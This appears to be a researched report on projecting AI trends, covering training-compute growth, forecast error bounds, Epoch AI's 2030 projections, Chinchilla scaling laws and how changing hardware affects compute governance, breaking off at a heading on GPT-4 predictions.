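# Projecting AI trends: what they predict about future systems and about control over computing power

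## What is being projected, and why computing power can be governed

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a measured trend, such as the amount of arithmetic used to build the largest systems, the scores those systems reach on standard tests, or the amount of computing that a dollar buys. These trends also matter to governments, because building an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power ("compute"). An authority that can find, count and restrict compute has some influence over who builds such systems. Governing AI this way is called compute governance. It depends on hardware and methods that keep changing, so judging whether it will still work in five years requires a forecast too.

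*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists about a hundred research questions, including one on each half of this report's subject. Question 97 is how to extrapolate from the trends and properties of current systems to future ones. Question 98 is "How could developments in AI-specific hardware impact the governability of compute?" Governability here means how far an authority can find, count and restrict AI chips and check their use. These questions matter because policymakers who see a development coming can set priorities and allocate money before it arrives. Researchers have already measured several of the relevant trends, and the paper suggests "assessing the accuracy of predictions based on the extrapolation of observed trends" as future work.

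The most ambitious forecasts can barely be assessed yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when machines will match people across most kinds of work, and finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning those whose date has passed and which can be marked right or wrong. (The review comes from RAND, a US research organisation; language models did most of the drafting, and researchers checked and revised it.) AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060, and a similar survey a year later gave 2047, but neither answer can be checked yet. Projections of training compute or chip performance a few years ahead are much narrower, but they can be checked soon.

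### Training, inference and the FLOP

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In training, a developer feeds data through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer, a picture or a piece of code. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular product gives a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference, citing company estimates between 60 and 90 percent.

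Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a form much like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations the chip performs per second. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who knows the speed of a group of chips can also calculate how long the group would need to reach a given total. This is useful because lawmakers have attached legal duties to models above certain totals.

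It is less clear which compute belongs in the total, because developers now build most systems in several stages. Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether compute spent on side processes should count. They also doubt that training compute always corresponds to risk, since a small model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed or mainly sold for training and running AI models. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed to render images. Researchers adopted GPUs for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Developers train a leading model on a cluster, which is thousands of these chips linked by fast networks in a data centre. The usual measure of a model's performance is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

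### Three curves that start out alike

To extend a trend, a forecaster has to choose a curve, and a short record often cannot settle the choice.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time. Training compute is the standard example. For notable models, it doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, according to figures used by Sastry and colleagues. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute, tend to take this form. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off below a ceiling. Benchmark scores must eventually level off because no system can get more than 100 percent of the answers right. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within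 two years of release.

The table below shows three made-up quantities that each start at 1. The exponential doubles every year. The power law is (1 + t/3)³, where t is the number of years. The S-curve nearly doubles each year at first but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Power law | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
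| 6 | 64 | 27 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 81 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 451 | 100 |

Up to year 3 the curves differ by at most about a fifth, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 10 the exponential is more than ten times higher than either of the others. The power law and the S-curve are close enough at that point that an observer might confuse them, but by year 20 the power law has passed 450 and is still climbing, while the S-curve has stopped growing.

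The curves can also combine, which makes a trend plotted against time hard to interpret. Suppose a model's error falls by 11 percent for every tenfold increase in training compute, and developers increase compute fourfold each year. The error then falls by about 7 percent a year, which looks like an exponential decline over time. If developers start increasing compute more slowly, the decline slows immediately, even though the scaling law has not changed. A forecaster who had extrapolated only from the error's decline over time would have had no warning. A scaling law also describes only error on the training task, such as predicting the next word. Sastry and colleagues caution that it does not always predict how well a model will do on a particular job, where improvement can come suddenly.

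### How far off a projection is likely to be

Even a forecaster with the right curve will make errors, because chance events push a trend off course. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large these errors are. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks persist, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the level from which the next year's change begins. The common method of fitting a straight line through the data instead treats every departure from the line as temporary.

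Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shock, in other words its typical size. Let m be the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new one, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so this term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m. A forecast τ years ahead multiplies any error in the drift by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the length of the record, error in the estimated growth rate contributes more variance than future shocks do.

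For a forecast four years ahead from a record of six yearly changes (seven yearly readings), the bracket is 4 + 16/6, or about 6.67, and its square root is 2.58. If σ is 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that a typical shock is a factor of two, multiplying by σ gives 0.77. Ten to the power of 0.77 is about 6, so one standard deviation in either direction runs from a sixth of the central forecast to six times it. If the drift were known exactly, the factor would still be about 4.

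The σ of 0.3 is an illustrative value, and a fairly high one. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, only DNA sequencing had noisier yearly changes. For transistors, σ is about 0.1, and the same calculation gives a factor of less than 2. But they also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier, and AI trends are fast.

The formula understates forecast errors for two reasons. First, a forecaster usually has to estimate σ from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and widens the factor in the example from 6 to 10. Second, shocks are not independent, because each year's shock tends to resemble the last. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, for the costs of products ranging from transistors to Japanese beer, using only the six most recent years of data each time, and compared them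 with what followed. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the correlation between shocks made the squared errors about twice as large. Including the correlation that best matched their results raises the factor in the example to roughly 19.

All of this assumes that the process stays the same, with one drift and one level of noise throughout. The formula therefore doesn't account for an approaching ceiling or an abrupt end to investment. Farmer and Lafond reply that their historical data contain several such breaks and that the forecasts remained useful anyway. That is more reassuring about a large pool of technologies than about any one AI trend with six or seven years of data. They had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, for showing no significant improvement over the full record, and a forecaster at the time could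 not have known which ones to drop.

Forecasting a technology's cost from something closer to a cause than the date may not help much either. *Wright's law* relates cost to the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, found that forecasts made this way were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time alone. In the great majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

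### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for using compute as a point of control. The first is that compute matters, since developers have generally produced the most capable models by using the most of it. The second is that governing it is feasible, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. In early 2024 a leading one held tens of thousands of chips in a building that could cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, then a leading chip from the US designer Nvidia, drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Such a site needs permits and a large power connection, and it shows up on satellite images. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost. A picture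 of a data centre also does not show what its computers are doing, because most data centres run ordinary workloads too, so an authority needs reports from the owner to find out.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is also rivalrous because while one user occupies a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are different because once someone has put a paper or a dataset online, others can easily copy it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government had this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

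Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. An inspector can count chips, and each type of chip has measurable specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips. A research team's talent has no comparable measures.

Finally, the supply chain depends on very few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needed to print the finest circuit patterns. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore affect almost the whole market, and US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment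 rely on this concentration.

The same authors rated compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
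| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are judgements, and someone else might grade a few entries one step higher or lower. The bottom row explains why Sastry and colleagues want oversight to start before a model exists. Running a single copy takes relatively little compute, and a thief or a user who has downloaded the weights can do it out of sight.

### Properties that can change

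Every "High" in the compute row reflects the hardware and market at a particular time. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the promise of compute governance depends largely on "empirical factors that could change". They argue that it works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They thought that long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions.

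Forecasters can quantify this erosion like any other trend. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed capability every year, and that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two and a half years, close to the rate Sastry and colleagues cite for GPUs. After five years, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 32 and the price of each operation by a factor of 4, so the cost of reaching that capability has fallen by a factor of 128. A training run that once cost $100 million now costs less than $1 million, and many more organisations can afford it. The error formula applies here too, so the true factor after five years could be far from 128.

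The other properties could change too. If developers learn to split a training run across many small sites, each site becomes harder to detect. As chips do more of their work with less precise numbers, computing power becomes harder to count, because an operation no longer means the same thing on every chip. Gaming chips may grow powerful enough to do work that controls on data-centre chips were meant to prevent. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would reduce the concentration of supply that the controls depend on. Hardware could also become easier to govern. One proposal would physically limit how many other chips a chip can connect to, so that nobody could assemble a very large cluster without permission.

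A serious reply to the pessimistic reading is that falling costs let more developers match older capabilities, but also let the best-funded developers spend their savings on still larger runs. Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, a small number of organisations will build the most capable ones, and regulators can reach those organisations through their compute. Control over the largest clusters would address most of the danger that comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not the danger from a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen. A cheap model with that ability is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

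Four questions are therefore worth asking about any projection of AI systems or the chips behind them. What was measured, and in what unit? What was projected from it, with which curve, how many years ahead and from how long a record? What happened, judged by results not used to make the projection? And for governance, did compute become easier or harder to detect, withhold or count as a result, or did its supply spread to more companies?

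## Training compute: the 2018 projection and the projections for 2030

The best-known early measurement of training compute is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 post that most people call "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the FLOP used to train prominent systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. Training compute rose by a factor of 300,000 between the two, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing a little more than tenfold a year.

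OpenAI gave no figure for any later year. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but the largest training runs at the time used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It wrote that the trend could last several more years with enough economic incentive.

AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much, or roughly 1.4 × 10²³. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 19.1 times in the 65 months from October 2017 to March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. That is an increase of about 570,000 times, to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the extrapolation was about 4,000 times too high.

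Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Even with a fairly high σ of 0.3, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard deviation of about a factor of ten for a forecast 5.4 years ahead based on five yearly changes.

### Why the 2018 rate did not last

Part of the error comes from the starting point. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was far above the trend for its time, and an extrapolation that begins there carries the excess forward. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that reused OpenAI's title, instead extended a trend line with the same 3.4-month doubling time. On that line, the largest model of May 2020 would have taken 20,000 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Ten doublings later, in March 2023, the line reaches about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 90 times the estimate for GPT-4,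 which is still a large error but much smaller than the factor of 4,000 from the extrapolation that begins at AlphaGo Zero.

The rest of the error comes from the rate, which OpenAI had fitted to only 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems and repeated the analysis. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months over nearly the same years, so OpenAI's rate was about right for the period it covered. But the 95 percent interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which produces a very wide range of projections over 65 months. Even the slowest rate in that interval, projected from AlphaGo Zero, gives ten times GPT-4's training compute.

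When Sevilla and colleagues extended the period to early 2022, the doubling time lengthened to 5.7 months. They suggested that growth may have slowed after 2017, but preferred the explanation that OpenAI's sample mixed ordinary research models with a few corporate flagships, such as AlphaGo, which appeared from late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times more compute. A trend line that starts with ordinary models and ends with flagships is steep partly because the kind of model changed. When the two groups are measured separately, training compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models from 2010 to 2022, and every 9.9 months for flagships from late 2015.

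The second explanation has a weakness, since Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the flagships by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off to match. Their figures also suggest a real slowdown among the flagships, whose training compute doubled every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards, although the first figure is based on seven systems. Epoch AI later suggested that researchers could scale up quickly before about 2018 because their experiments were small compared with the computing power they could have bought. Past roughly 10²² FLOP, it said, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch also leaves the two largest AlphaGo systems out of its trend because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

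The slower trend can also be checked against GPT-4, which came out a year after Sevilla and colleagues published the trend. Their line for flagships ended at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Thirteen more months at their rate gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. The projection is low because the line runs through the middle of the flagships and GPT-4 set a record. Applying the same rate from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier record-holder, gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the GPT-4 estimate. A trend fitted to the largest models is therefore better for forecasting the size of the largest model, although a few extreme cases have more influence on it.

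Cost alone meant that training compute could not keep growing at the 2018 rate for much longer. Carey (2018) warned within two months of OpenAI's post that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser calculated that at $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the price of renting Google's AI chips at the time, the largest model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. It would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. Chips would have run out even sooner, since by the end of 2025 training a single model would have required every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

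Lohn and Musser were right that the trend had to break, and they thought it might have broken already. But they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. GPT-4 came out a year later and used more than 60 times the compute of GPT-3. They had estimated that a "GPT-4" with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Their compute estimate is within a factor of two of Epoch's figure for the real model, though the agreement may be partly luck, since they had to guess the model's size.

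### How Epoch AI counts the compute and explains its growth

Outsiders estimate training compute in two ways, both of which OpenAI described in 2018. The first is to count arithmetic operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve.

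Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, for anyone to try both methods. Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the two methods agree if utilisation was a little under 40 percent. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, and its two results for AlexNet differed by less than 10 percent.

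By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI analysis splits the slightly slower growth in leading models of all kinds since 2018, 4.2x a year, into three parts:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Approximate share of growth |
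|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6 instead of 4.2 because Epoch lacks some of the data for many models. Utilisation seems to have improved by about a tenth each year, but Epoch left it out because the estimate is based on too few models.

Individual training runs now use many more chips. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results from the next two years used 10 to 100. GPT-4's training in 2022 used about 24,000, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of this growth.

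### Four years ahead at 4x, 5x and 6x

The largest training run that Epoch lists is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Four more years of growth at each end of Epoch's interval, and at its centre, give:

| Growth per year | Factor over four years | Largest run in mid-2029 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 256 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 5x | 625 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
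| 6x | 1,296 | 6.5 × 10²⁹ |

The fastest case is five times the slowest. This spread is too narrow because Epoch's interval covers only error in the estimated growth rate, not future shocks such as a financial crisis or a new training method.

There is some evidence that the method works over shorter periods. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4. Growth of 4x to 5x a year gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits well, but Epoch had estimated that rate partly from GPT-4 itself. Among models older than GPT-3, compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models in general and 6.9x for the largest. Those rates give a much wider range, from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still contains the correct value.

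### What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need

Extrapolation of this kind ignores physical limits. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four of these limits and estimated how large a training run each would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute and in line with growth of 4x a year.

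| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

(An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one Nvidia H100 provides.)

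Epoch expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's demand, or 6 gigawatts. In 2024 all US data centres together drew about 20 gigawatts on average.

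The training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million, which was Epoch's central estimate for 2030. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip.

The data estimate uses a rule of thumb from scaling laws that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is then 6 × (tokens/20) × tokens, or 0.3 × tokens². The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is short of the target, so Epoch added images and video to make up the difference. The data estimate is Epoch's least certain, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude. Because compute grows with the square of the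 data, developers need only double the data to use four times the compute.

Latency, the time needed to pass signals between chips, limits how much computation a training run can do in a few months. A model learns from data in batches, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the network before the next can begin. Adding chips lets a developer use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches teach the model little more. Epoch put the limit from latency well above 2 × 10²⁹.

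Whether anyone would pay was a question that Epoch AI left mostly open. The cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The constraints in late 2026

Power and chips have so far kept up with these projections. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, the low end of what the earlier study expected at a single site by 2030. Such a site takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. Training one model on all of it for nine months, at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, would use about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run that began in November 2026 would finish in August 2027, about when training compute would reach the same total if it grew 5x a year from Grok 4.

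Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The same calculation gives 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October of that year, which is less than the 4.5 × 10²⁸ implied by growth of 4x a year and the roughly 9 × 10²⁸ implied by growth of 5x. Hyperion, the largest known site, would therefore no longer be enough on its own at the precision most common in 2024. This does not show that growth must slow, because training with 8-bit numbers could double the site's output and a company could link several sites.

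Chip supply allows a more direct test of the 2024 study, which assumed that manufacturers would make 30 to 100 percent more AI chips each year and that new chips would be 44 percent faster each year. Together, these assumptions imply that the total computing power of chips made each year grows between 1.9x and 2.9x annually. According to Epoch AI, the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5x, in the upper part of that range, after a surge of roughly 6x in 2023. A listing in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed processors in the third quarter of 2026. For comparison, Epoch had put the entire world's stock at the start of 2024 at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

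The study assumed that a company could put about 80 percent of its compute into training new models when it began a large run. That now looks too high, because Epoch AI has since estimated that AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The estimate is an average over the year, so a company could still concentrate its compute on a single run for a short time, but 80 percent for many months seems less plausible.

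Data and latency are harder to track because leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets or batches. There is some evidence that a run can be spread over several clusters, which would ease the limit on power at any one site. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several. The 2024 study had calculated that distance would not be an obstacle. Exchanging updates over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre takes about 0.11 seconds of travel time, which still permits 240 million updates in 300 days. OpenAI's experience supports the general idea, although its clusters may have been much closer together.

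### Growth after 2027

A third of past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and at some point this advantage outweighs the extra training time.

A simple model gives the limit on the length of a training run. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run starts. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g per year, a run of L years delivers useful compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's central estimate.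 If algorithms improve only 2x a year, the same formula gives 12 months.

Training runs have been lengthening by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and on that trend they reach the limit around May 2027. The 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. If runs stopped lengthening, training compute would grow by about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. If this happened in May 2027, the central projection for mid-2029 would halve, from 3.1 × 10²⁹ to 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster than before.

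They would have to get those chips from a supply that grows only 2.5x a year, so training runs that grow 5x a year must double their share of all chip time each year. That share has some room to grow. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a company could move all of its research and development compute into one final run, the share could double every year for a little over three years. In practice it could move less, because it needs experiments to decide what to train.

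Epoch AI nevertheless expects growth to continue. *AI in 2030*, its September 2025 report, argued that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all last until 2030. Epoch thought the most likely causes of a break in these trends were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or a change in how AI is developed, such as automating much of the research.

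*Slowdown After 2028*, in contrast, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so an increase that recently took about six years would take 20 to 25. It also argues that natural text will run out around the same time, which would make developers depend more on training models to reason. The essay cites signs that current methods of doing this mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

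Epoch's case and the essay's are closer than they seem, because Epoch's is mainly about the period up to 2030 and the essay's is mainly about what follows. The chip figures support a position between the two, since growth in chip supply shows no sign of stopping abruptly but is too slow to sustain 5x annual growth in training compute indefinitely. Once training runs stop getting longer and can't take a larger share of the chips, growth in their compute has to fall towards the growth in supply, which is now 2.5x a year.

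### GPT-5 and the missing figures

The trend in the largest training runs may also become less informative if developers find better uses for their compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the GPT series. OpenAI had taken a smaller model and expanded its post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text and includes practice at solving problems.

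Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT generation took roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told the publication he believed OpenAI had been dismayed that its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's motives, but if it is right, the company stopped following the trend because a larger run had become a poor use of its compute, not because of any of the four physical constraints. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's drop in training compute. Outsiders will need a credible estimate of GPT-6's training compute to check that forecast.

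Such estimates are hard to make. Counting the arithmetic requires the number of parameters and tokens, and the other method requires the number of chips and the length of the run. If a developer publishes none of these figures, outsiders must work from prices, speeds and remarks by staff. Epoch's list gives the largest *known* run, so if the biggest runs are also the most secret, its trend could be slower than the real one without anyone noticing. Estimates can remain wide even when a developer discloses its finances. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported its research spending on compute when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but Denain and Wu could only estimate that training one of its video models cost between $5 million and $51 million.

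The same gap affects compute governance. Larger clusters are easier to detect, but it has become harder to infer what happens inside them, because one training run can now use several sites. In 2025, someone who could see only the size of OpenAI's clusters could not have told that its newest model was not its largest.

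## Predicting a large model from small ones: GPT-4 and after

A developer usually gets only one attempt at its largest training run, so it wants to know in advance roughly how good the model will be. The standard method is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to the planned size. The curve plots results against compute, or against the amount of data and the number of parameters, instead of against the date. This kind of forecast doesn't predict when a model will arrive, but a developer can make and check it within a single project.

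### The formula and a worked example

The curve predicts the model's loss, a measure of its error. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent (e⁻²).

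The most widely used scaling law for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

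Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula mainly to choose between a bigger model and more data. They concluded that developers should increase both at about the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, and the training compute (6 × N × D) was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier model four times the size, had used roughly the same compute, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests.

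The table shows Chinchilla's loss calculated both with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7, β = 0.2849) and with later corrected values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658).

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
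| Loss with ten times the parameters and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the 2022 study's lead authors later confirmed. Two features of the original results had suggested a problem. The constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although Chinchilla used 20 and two other methods in the same study supported 20. The reported uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

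The two fits look much alike when plotted against the small models, but they differ by 0.05 for Chinchilla, by 0.08 for a model with a hundred times its compute, and by 0.12 in the limit, where only E is left. A developer can therefore miss a mistake in the constants whose effect grows beyond the range of its data.

The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance of model size and data holds under various changes to the analysis. Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that when it is fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.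 Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that choices about training, measurement and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. Many of the papers omitted details needed to reproduce the work.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

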